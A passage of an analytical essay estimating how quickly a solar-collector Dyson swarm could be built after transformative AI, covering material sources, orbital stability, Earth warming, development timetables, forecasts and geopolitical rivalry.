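Mercury's strong sunlight makes it the best place for the industry to grow, but it is hard to reach. By Smith's figures, a direct flight needs a velocity change of 12.6 kilometres a second to enter orbit there, compared with 2.8 at Mars. Mercury also has no air to slow a lander.

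The Moon has less mass than Mercury but is easier to work on. Engineers on Earth could operate machines there with a delay of under three seconds, and a replacement part could arrive within a week. Lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes less than a third of the energy needed on Mercury. Few people would agree to dismantling the whole Moon, but its mass would give 1.7 kilograms per square metre of swarm, enough for satellites up to roughly twice as heavy as Smith's.

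Small bodies have another advantage. With half the power lifting mass, the most that a body can shed from its surface is

3σT⁴ / (Gρ) kilograms a second

where σ is now the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T the surface temperature and ρ the density. The radius cancels out, so a small body can shed as much mass a second as a planet of the same density. Ceres, being less dense, can shed mass at 1,000 K about 2.5 times as fast as Mercury, and machines could work on a hundred asteroids at once.

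The asteroid belt, however, is too far from the Sun. Spread over a sphere at that distance, its mass would come to barely a gram per square metre, so the collectors have to move inwards. Thin ones can do this by sailing on sunlight. Tilted at the best angle, a bare iron film could spiral down to Mercury's distance in about three years from Ceres, or half a year from the Moon. The time grows in proportion to the collector's mass per square metre, so one of 100 grams per square metre would take about 40 years from Ceres and 7 from the Moon. Forty years is eight times Armstrong and Sandberg's processing lag, and would slow growth badly unless the heavier collectors had engines or a mass driver threw them inwards. The Moon therefore looks like the better source for a fast start, with asteroids as a later supplement.

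### Smith's swarm at Mars

Smith chose Mars for its mild temperatures and the short trip, and kept Mercury as a second option. In his design, 5.5 billion satellites orbit Mars, each with a mirror ten metres in radius. They focus sunlight onto stations on the ground, which turn it into electricity and beam it to receivers in orbit around the Earth. Between 0.74% and 2.77% of the light that strikes the mirrors becomes power on Earth. The paper's abstract wrongly calls this a share of the Sun's output. The swarm would deliver 18.5 terawatts, the world's energy use in 2019, about fifty years after the first equipment leaves for Mars.

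Several of Smith's inputs are wrong. He puts Mars 1.88 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but 1.88 is the length of the Martian year in Earth years, and the correct figure is 1.52. Sunlight at Mars is therefore about 1.5 times as strong as he assumes, and a third of the satellites are unnecessary. He also gives the mirrors a thickness of five centimetres and a mass of 89 kilograms. Mirrors that thick would weigh 89 tonnes, and the stated mass fits a thickness of 0.05 millimetres. A more serious mistake is the orbit, which is only 55 kilometres up. Even the thin Martian air would stop a 290-kilogram satellite with so large a mirror within seconds. A higher orbit would avoid this, but the beams would spread more on the way down. At 300 kilometres, each ground station would need about 30 times the area.

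Even with all of this fixed, 18.5 terawatts is about 5 × 10^-14 of the Sun's output. Adding it to today's energy supply would be one of the 44 doublings needed to reach that output.

The growth in the model is also much slower than in a self-copying industry. One mass driver launches a satellite every five seconds, and Smith adds one driver a year. With a single driver the swarm misses its target even after 125 years. With the yearly addition, it gets there in 47 years if 90% of the power stays on Mars for construction. Smith calls this exponential, but a fixed number of new drivers each year makes the swarm grow with the square of time:

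N ≈ 3.2 × 10^6 × t²

with t in years. At that pace, delivering power equal to the Sun's whole output would take about 190 million years, even if Mars had room and material for the satellites. The design shows what a large, conventional space programme might do, and it is no evidence for a fast route to Type II.

### Shade and heat inside the swarm

A finished swarm can't easily catch all the light. Two circular orbits of the same size always cross, so collectors must fly at slightly different distances from the Sun, and those further in shade those further out. For many small collectors on random orbits, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives the share of light they catch as

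1 − e^(−τ)

where τ is their total area divided by the area of the sphere. Exactly enough area to cover the sphere (τ = 1) catches 63% of the light. Catching 90% takes 2.3 times the area, and 99% takes 4.6 times. Careful steering could reduce the waste, but builders in a hurry might prefer to stop at 63%, which costs them less than one doubling.

Collectors also warm each other. A lone collector at Mercury's distance reaches about 480 K, because it can radiate heat from both faces. In a complete swarm, other collectors absorb the heat from its inner face, so it can lose heat only from its outer face, and its temperature rises to about 570 K, or 300 °C. Common solar cells work badly at such temperatures. Keeping them near 80 °C would mean building the swarm at about the Earth's distance from the Sun, where covering the sphere takes 6.7 times as much film.

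### Keeping the collectors apart

Lacki studied what happens to swarms when nobody steers them any more. If collectors move on random orbits through a thick shell, each one can expect a collision after about

t ≈ T / (2πF)

where T is the time one orbit takes and F the share of the sky that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance this is 0.16 years, or two months. At Mercury's distance it is two weeks.

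Each collision throws out fragments that break other collectors, so the fragments multiply. Lacki simulated this cascade and found that it would destroy a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun in a little over two days. Objects on crossing orbits at that distance meet at tens of kilometres a second, while a typical satellite breaks up when something its own size hits it at 0.3 kilometres a second. No material made of atoms could survive such a collision much above 11 kilometres a second. *Dust to Dust* (2026), a later paper on the relics of vanished civilisations, also finds that a filled swarm would destroy itself at once if its orbits became random, but it estimates that sparser swarms would last around a million years.

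Builders would choose ordered orbits rather than random ones. Lacki's safest arrangement is a set of nested circular rings whose tilt changes gradually with distance from the Sun, so neighbours travel almost side by side and bump gently if they touch. This arrangement uses space poorly, because if the rings stay as far apart as the collectors are wide, even solid rings filling a shell a tenth as thick as its radius would cover only 5% of the sky. Flat collectors that always face the Sun could pass each other much more closely, but only while each holds its position and angle.

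Lightweight collectors are the hardest to keep in their orbits. By Lacki's formula, sunlight could push a bare iron film well off its orbit in as little as 1.6 revolutions, less than five months at Mercury's distance. A collector of 3.92 kilograms per square metre would take about two centuries to drift that far. The same push lets a thin collector steer without fuel, so the problem is keeping collectors working and under control. A full swarm would need 42 million billion collectors of one square kilometre each. If one in a million lost control each year, 1,300 would fail every second, and something would have to catch each one before it drifted into the next ring.

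Jupiter's gravity is a slower threat. It elongates orbits tilted more than about 39 degrees from Jupiter's own, and Lacki expects planets like it to wreck an untended swarm within a few million years. These threats don't stop a civilisation from building a swarm in decades, because it can steer the collectors while it is using them. Steering does add equipment to every collector, and the unit that holds the electronics and steering makes up two-thirds of the weight of Smith's satellites.

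### What a swarm would do to the Earth

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated how a sphere of silicon solar cells would change the Earth's temperature. He concluded that life on Earth could continue only if the sphere lay outside the Earth's orbit, and that the planet would warm even then. According to Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?*, he found that a complete swarm near the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 degrees, enough to boil the oceans.

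A simple calculation gives a result close to that. A black sphere just outside the Earth's orbit absorbs the Sun's whole output and has to reach about 394 K to radiate it away. The Earth then receives sunlight on one side and thermal radiation from the sphere in every direction. A black planet at the Earth's distance would warm from 279 K to about 416 K, a rise of 137 degrees.

Peters's alternative is a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would generate 15.6 × 10^24 watts, or 4% of the Sun's output, which rates 1.92 on Sagan's scale, nearly Type II. It would warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees, so the headline of Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* applies to the complete sphere but not to this partial one.

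The partial sphere needs 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon. If all of Mercury's rock is as rich in silicon as its crust, it holds less than a quarter of that. If the cells were 25% efficient, the silicon would be about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Binder's perovskite layers are hundreds of times thinner, so the partial sphere needs this much silicon because of the type of cell chosen.

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would lie inside the Earth's orbit and cut off the Earth's sunlight as more collectors were added. Its builders could leave a gap that moves with the Earth while losing almost no power. But the collectors would turn two-thirds of the light they catch into heat and radiate it in all directions. At the Earth, this would add about 900 watts of infrared per square metre to the 1,360 watts of sunlight, enough to warm a black planet by nearly 40 degrees.

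A screen that reflected infrared and let visible light through could protect the Earth. It would have to cover the whole glowing swarm, which would be 46 degrees wide in the sky. The screen would need about 0.003% of the swarm's area if it were placed 1.5 million kilometres sunward of the Earth, where an object can keep pace with the planet. It would also have to be ready early, because the warming passes two degrees when the swarm covers only a twentieth of the sphere. At a doubling time of 7.6 months, the swarm would cover the rest in less than three years.

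## How soon after transformative AI Type II could be reached

Before a swarm can start growing, engineers have to design machines that can copy themselves beyond Earth, and industry has to grow large enough to launch them. The machines then have to start working with nobody near enough to fix them. A shorter doubling time does little to shorten these early stages, but it speeds up the growth that follows. Once the swarm catches a twentieth of the Sun's light, it needs only about four more doublings to catch all of it.

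### Developing the machines

The boldest claims are about how fast AI could develop new technology. Denain and Ho quote a prediction by Cotra that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would, after a year or two, probably develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". They find one part of the argument for this quite plausible, that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. They are much less sure of the other part, that enough excellent researchers could then invent almost anything within a couple of years, because the time must depend on the technology. A nuclear weapon, for example, is probably much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work.

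The spacecraft shows how inventing a technology differs from using it. At 90% of the speed of light, each kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy. Even with no losses, launching a one-kilogram probe would take just under two hours of the world's present energy supply, and launching a 1,000-tonne ship would take about 190 years of it. AI might produce a sound design for the ship in two years, but launching it would require an industry far larger than today's, as would reaching Type II.

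Denain and Ho want some researchers to estimate the difficulty directly, in three steps:

1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local material and launches the copies onwards.
2. State what the AI is like: how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

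The proposal appeared in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI but represents only the views of Denain and Ho. They don't accept economic growth as a substitute for such estimates, because someone could know that world output had risen a hundredfold without knowing whether humans had spread to the stars.

One objection is that nobody can predict what a mind far cleverer than ours would do. The paper responds by considering, as a limiting case, a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If these AIs could build a technology in a few years, cleverer ones could too. If they probably couldn't, the analysis at least shows which further abilities would matter. This reasoning is better at showing that a technology is achievable than at ruling one out, because a superintelligence might find a route that no human expert had thought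 of.

The third step can at least be started for a self-copying factory on the Moon. Testing sets a minimum time, because each generation takes at least one replication time. If engineers want to see three generations before they trust a machine that copies itself in a year, the test takes three years, no matter how many AIs monitor it. A machine that copies itself in a month would need only three months, but it would rely on materials and processes further from anything in production today.

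The successes that Denain and Ho cite suggest how long hardware usually takes to follow calculation. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites preceded the hardware by about 19 years. AI could shorten such delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if the supply of computing power stops growing. That pace would cut a 41-year delay to about four years.

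A self-copying factory is a much bigger job than a rocket, though. If it would take people 50 to 100 years at the ordinary pace, it would take AI five to ten. This range is a guess, and no published study could replace it.

### Getting a seed off the Earth

Industry on Earth can grow while the designers work. In Binder's model, the first two doublings take 6.6 years if half of output is invested, so they would mostly overlap with development.

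The Earth has room for at most 13 of the 44 doublings, and space will need more than the remaining 31. Nobody can lift the Earth's industry into orbit, so growth in space has to start again from whatever seed the Earth can launch. NASA's design for a lunar factory needs 1.7 megawatts for 100 tonnes, or 17 watts per kilogram. At that ratio, the number of doublings needed in space depends on the mass of the seed as follows.

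| Mass of the seed | Power it draws | Doublings from there to the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 1.7 megawatts | 68 |
| 100,000 tonnes | 1.7 gigawatts | 58 |
| 1 billion tonnes | 17 terawatts, close to the world's present supply | 44 |

Only a seed of ten trillion tonnes would leave just 31 doublings.

Each time industry on Earth doubles, the same share of it can launch a seed twice as large, which saves one doubling in space. If industry grows equally fast in both places, delaying the launch hardly changes when Type II is reached. If factories in space double more slowly, because they break down more often or wait for imported parts, building up on Earth first is faster.

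A seed of 100,000 tonnes might be large enough to include its own chip plant, and rockets now in development could carry it to the Moon. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) includes a slow scenario for SpaceX's Starship rocket, with about 1,095 launches in 2031. At 150 tonnes each, those launches would put about 160,000 tonnes into low Earth orbit. Landing a tonne on the Moon probably takes ten tonnes or more in low orbit, most of it fuel. The seed would then need about 7,000 launches, which would take about six years at that rate, or less than two if the launch industry were four times larger.

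### Three timetables

The next table adds up the stages for three doubling times. It assumes that developing the machines would take 50 years of engineering at the ordinary pace if they double yearly, 70 if they double every three months and 100 if they double monthly. AI is assumed to do this work ten times faster. The two doublings on Earth happen at the same time, so their row shows only the time for the slower one. The table also allows two years to launch a 100,000-tonne seed to the Moon and one year to set it up.

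| Years needed | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, with two doublings on Earth alongside | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Launching and setting up the seed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 58 doublings in space | 58 | 14.5 | 5 |
| Extra time at the end for heat or transport | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 44.5 | 38 |
| Total without the extra time | 68 | 24.5 | 18 |

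The last 20 years come from limits on heat and material. Because of waste heat, launching even a bare iron film from Mercury would take about 22 years. Some of that time overlaps with the last few doublings, so the launch adds 17 to 22 years, depending on the scenario. Collectors weighing 50 grams per square metre could come from the asteroid belt instead, but they would take about 20 years to sail on sunlight to Mercury's distance from the Sun.

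If industry in space doubles every year, its growth takes two-thirds of the total time. If it doubles every three months, the final delay is the longest stage. If it doubles every month, the 58 doublings take five of the 38 years, while development and the final delay take nearly 80% of the total. Doubling every week instead would save less than four years.

Industry could also start slowly and speed up. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, the doubling time halves every five doublings. If it levels off at the 16 days of Binder's solar design, the 58 doublings take about nine years, which is between the three-month and monthly timetables.

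The final delay is less certain than any other except development. Launching collectors as heavy as Binder's plastic panel from Mercury would take 280 years in any of the three timetables. Builders could shorten this with mass drivers in the asteroid belt, which could throw collectors onto a path that reaches Mercury's distance in about a year, although the collectors would arrive 15 kilometres a second too fast and have to brake. Builders could also stop early. Once heat sets the launch rate, a tenth of the swarm takes a tenth of the time, so the film for it could leave Mercury in just over two years. Catching a tenth of the Sun's light would rate 1.96 on Sagan's scale.

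Reaching Type II a few years after transformative AI would require almost every entry in the monthly column to shrink at the same time. The claim that it could be reached within decades is much easier to defend, as long as the doubling time is months and the collectors are light.

### What people have forecast

In an online discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting very fast AI progress, estimated that dismantling Mercury might take about four years if a colony of a million tonnes doubled every month. The colony would have to grow by about 14 powers of ten to match Mercury's mass. That is 48 doublings, so his arithmetic is right. He said he was ignoring heat, and suggested that builders might use many cold asteroids instead. His estimate covers only the growth in space, which is one row of the table, and he didn't estimate the other rows in that discussion.

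In early 2025 he expected human-level AI around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three more. He thought energy use would reach a thousand times its present level around then or shortly afterwards. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, and solar panels covering all the land on Earth could supply only about nine. If fuels or fusion supplied the energy, the heat would warm the Earth by about 11 degrees. So even this growth, which is far short of Type II, would require either industry in space or a very hot planet in the early 2030s. Another forecaster, Ege Erdil, expected the same thousandfold increase in 2177.

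The forum post that favoured asteroids over Mercury gives the most specific dates for a swarm. Its author thinks construction could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives, and would take 20 to 60 years, so it would be finished between about 2055 and 2120. The range comes largely from the unpublished model, and when a reader asked for the reasons behind it, the author called it a subjective opinion. The table above suggests 28 to 81 years from the first launches. The two estimates broadly agree, but both start from Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation.

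Forecasters without a stake in the idea give it very little chance in the near term. On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred's (2024) question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* stood at 1% in December 2024, with 37 forecasters, and had fallen to 0.3% by November 2025, with 46. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across nearly all mental tasks.) The question belongs to Metaculus' series *Five Years After AGI* (2024), which assumes that AI doesn't cause human extinction, so fear of extinction can't explain the low forecast.

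Metaculus forecasters doubt that growth will be fast after AGI. They expect humanity to use 422,000 terawatt-hours a year five years after AGI, about 2.5 times as much as now. In a February 2025 copy of *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024), they gave a 0.4% chance that annual use would exceed 100 million terawatt-hours, some 600 times today's level. In October 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year. If energy use grew at that rate, it would double about every ten years and take more than four centuries to reach the Sun's output.

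These groups of forecasters are small. Even people who accept monthly doublings could agree with the 0.3%, because in all three timetables the seed is still on the ground five years after transformative AI. The answers therefore can't show whether a forecaster expects a swarm in 40 years or never expects one.

People are less dismissive over longer periods. *Manifold*, a site where users bet play money, had a market called *In what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?*, which counted a structure only if it captured at least 1% of the Sun's output. In December 2025 the odds were 4% for the years up to 2049, 12% for 2050–2074, 25% for 2075–2199, and 59% for "never". These odds deserve little weight, because people who bet on "never" can't expect to be paid and there was no option for dates after 2199.

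Cotra has also forecast the stages leading up to a swarm. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (Wilbin, 2026) quotes her as seeing "a pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. She reasons that AI will automate all intellectual work. Neither forecast covers how long the first self-copying factory in space would take, but a self-sufficient industry on Earth would remove one of the main reasons to doubt that such a factory is possible.

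### Solar-powered computing in orbit

Companies already plan to put large amounts of solar power in space, but they would build the satellites on Earth. Forethought reports that SpaceX filed an application with the American communications regulator in early 2026 for up to a million data-centre satellites. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, its plan for satellites carrying AI chips. A Chinese constellation has 12 working satellites and has run an AI model on them.

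A solar panel gains less from being in Earth orbit than near Mercury, but in an orbit that stays in sunlight it still collects three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground, and it needs no batteries for the night. Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit would cost about as much as off-grid power on Earth does today if launches cost $250 a kilogram, compared with about $1,500 now. At $50 a kilogram, it would be cheaper than every current source on the ground. Forethought expects orbital computing to remain a small share of the total until 2030, but thinks space could credibly take much of the new capacity in the 2030s.

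| | Power | Doublings short of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites launched in 2031, slow scenario | 4 gigawatts | 56 |
| A million satellites, if each used 100 kilowatts | 100 gigawatts | 52 |
| World energy supply in 2025 | 19 terawatts | 44 |

Even the full million satellites would use about half a percent as much power as the world does now. Without self-copying, the fleet can't keep doubling. Forethought assumes that satellites last five years and that failures disable about 9% of their computing each year, because failed chips can't be replaced. If launches added a steady 4 gigawatts a year, the fleet would level off below 20 gigawatts.

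The satellites are also far too heavy to be a model for a Dyson swarm. In the slow scenario, each kilogram launched supports about 24 watts of computing. At that ratio, computers using a third of the Sun's output would weigh about 16 times as much as Mercury. The best lightweight radiators that Forethought considers shed about 360 watts per kilogram, so the radiators alone would weigh slightly more than Mercury, unless the computers could run much hotter than today's chips.

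These projects might still shorten the timetable. They would pay for cheaper rockets and practice in building large radiators, and create customers in space. A lunar factory that still imported its chips and could make only panels, frames and radiators could sell those parts to companies that would otherwise have to launch them from Earth.

### Who would pay

Landing 100,000 tonnes on the Moon would require launching at least a million tonnes into low Earth orbit. At today's price of $1,500 a kilogram, the launches would cost $1.5 trillion, not including the machines. Forethought estimates that the price would fall to about $93 a kilogram if each Starship flew ten times. The launches would then cost roughly $90 billion, which a large company or a government could afford if it expected something in return.

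How long the owners wait for a return depends on the doubling time. Ten doublings would turn the seed's 1.7 gigawatts into 1.7 terawatts, nearly a tenth of the world's energy supply. This would take ten months with monthly doubling or ten years with yearly doubling, if the owners put everything the factory makes back into growth. Selling half of its output would double the time.

However, commercial demand for more power would probably run out long before Type II. A government or company that kept doubling its power output after that would have other reasons, such as running enormous numbers of AIs or staying ahead of a rival.

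### Law and rivalry

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon, planets or asteroids as territory, and since 2015 American law has let companies own what they mine there. Neither limits how many collectors one owner may put around the Sun. A takeover of the Sun's output is therefore completely legal at present, according to the forum post. That is probably too strong, because the treaty also requires states to consult others before activities that could cause harmful interference, though it doesn't give those others a veto.

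A small head start could become a large advantage. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their industries is

2^(lead / doubling time)

A leader one year ahead has twice as much industry as its rival if both double yearly, 16 times as much if they double every three months, and about 4,100 times as much if they double every month. According to the forum post's estimate, a rival starting four years late would have to invest 80 times as much to catch up, which matches a doubling time of 7.6 months. The leader could then put collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's, until heat stopped anyone from moving further in.

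Kokotajlo replied that the size of the prize would prevent such leads. If waiting a year means falling hopelessly behind, every country with the technology will start immediately, and on Earth. He may be right about countries that have the technology at the same time. But a firm with the only working design would have no one to race against, at least for a while.

Rivalry could therefore speed up the early stages and make the later ones dangerous. Countries that expected to lose would have a reason to attack while the leader's industry was still small. An attacker could also easily sabotage a large swarm by setting off a chain of collisions.

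In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by at most a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. The industry sells few products to regulated consumer markets and already automates as much of its own research as it can. If suppliers were slow, AI companies could do the suppliers' work themselves. Her argument is reasonable for chip design, but it applies poorly to a project that would change the amount of heat reaching every country on Earth.

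Governments would have little time to settle such a dispute. A swarm at Mercury's distance would warm the Earth by two degrees while still 4.3 doublings from completion. If growth continued at the same rate, governments would then have about four years to respond with yearly doubling, 13 months with three-month doubling and four months with monthly doubling. International agreements usually take longer than four months, so any rule about sunlight for the Earth would have to be in place before the swarm was large enough to matter. Heat or transport limits on growth would give negotiators more time.

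### Choosing to wait

A civilisation that could build a swarm might decide not to, or not yet. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) discuss "Plan A" on a podcast. The plan is an agreed slowdown in AI development that would spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Even under this plan, they describe growth as "roughly doubling every year", with fewer than one American in ten still in paid work by the mid-2030s. If they mean that output doubles every year, it would grow as fast under the plan as in the slowest of the three timetables. A deal to slow AI therefore might not delay Type II much.

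Humanity could choose to wait longer. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would work out what it values before spreading to the stars. The Sun has about five billion years of steady output left, so a century's delay would waste about two parts in a hundred million of it. The lost sunlight would give a civilisation that cared about the distant future hardly any reason to hurry.

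Even if a civilization has reason to wait, its members might hurry for fear of each other. Waiting is safe only if everyone waits, and checking that would mean watching for small factories on the Moon and thousands of asteroids. A seed factory of 100,000 tonnes would take thousands of rocket launches, which are easy to see. A smaller seed would be easier to hide but would need up to ten more doublings to reach the same size. If it doubled monthly, that would take less than a year, so inspectors enforcing an agreement to wait would have to find it early.

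### After the last doubling

Fast growth in energy use would end much sooner than slow growth. At 2.3% a year, energy use would take 1,350 years to reach the Sun's total output. In the three timetables it takes between 18 and 88 years, after which the Sun can't supply any more. In *The future of growth*, Vinding (2017) points out that exponential growth in nature tends not to last. People, for example, stop growing in their late teens. He argues from physics that technology and the economy must follow the same pattern.

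Fusing fuel from the planets could postpone the limit slightly. Jupiter contains enough deuterium, the form of hydrogen easiest to fuse, to match the Sun's output for about 2,000 years. But if power use kept doubling every year, the deuterium would be gone in about ten years. People could also get more value from each joule, so the economy might keep growing for some time after its energy use stopped growing.

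Once a civilisation captures all the Sun's light, any more would have to come from other stars. The nearest system, Alpha Centauri, is a little over four light-years away, and its three stars together emit about twice as much light as the Sun. A civilisation that wanted to keep doubling its energy supply every year would need the output of about 20 Suns by the time its first ship could arrive, even at the speed of light. Capturing all of Alpha Centauri's light would bring its total to only about three Suns, and it would have to build another swarm first.

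From then on distance sets the pace. After t years of expansion at the speed of light, a civilisation has reached a sphere with a radius of t light-years. If stars are spread evenly, the number within reach grows as t³, so the fastest possible growth is

3 / t per year

Each doubling requires the sphere's radius to grow by 26%. After 100 years of expansion at the speed of light, growth is limited to 3% a year, and the next doubling takes 26 years. After about 130 years, the limit falls below the 2.3% a year at which energy use has historically grown on Earth. After 1,000 years it is 0.3%, and the next doubling takes 260 years. Actual growth would be slower, because ships would travel below the speed of light and the Milky Way is a fairly thin disc, so beyond several hundred light-years the number of stars reached rises more like the square of the elapsed time. The galaxy has at least 100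 billion stars, about 37 doublings from a single star, and light takes roughly 75,000 years to reach its far edge.
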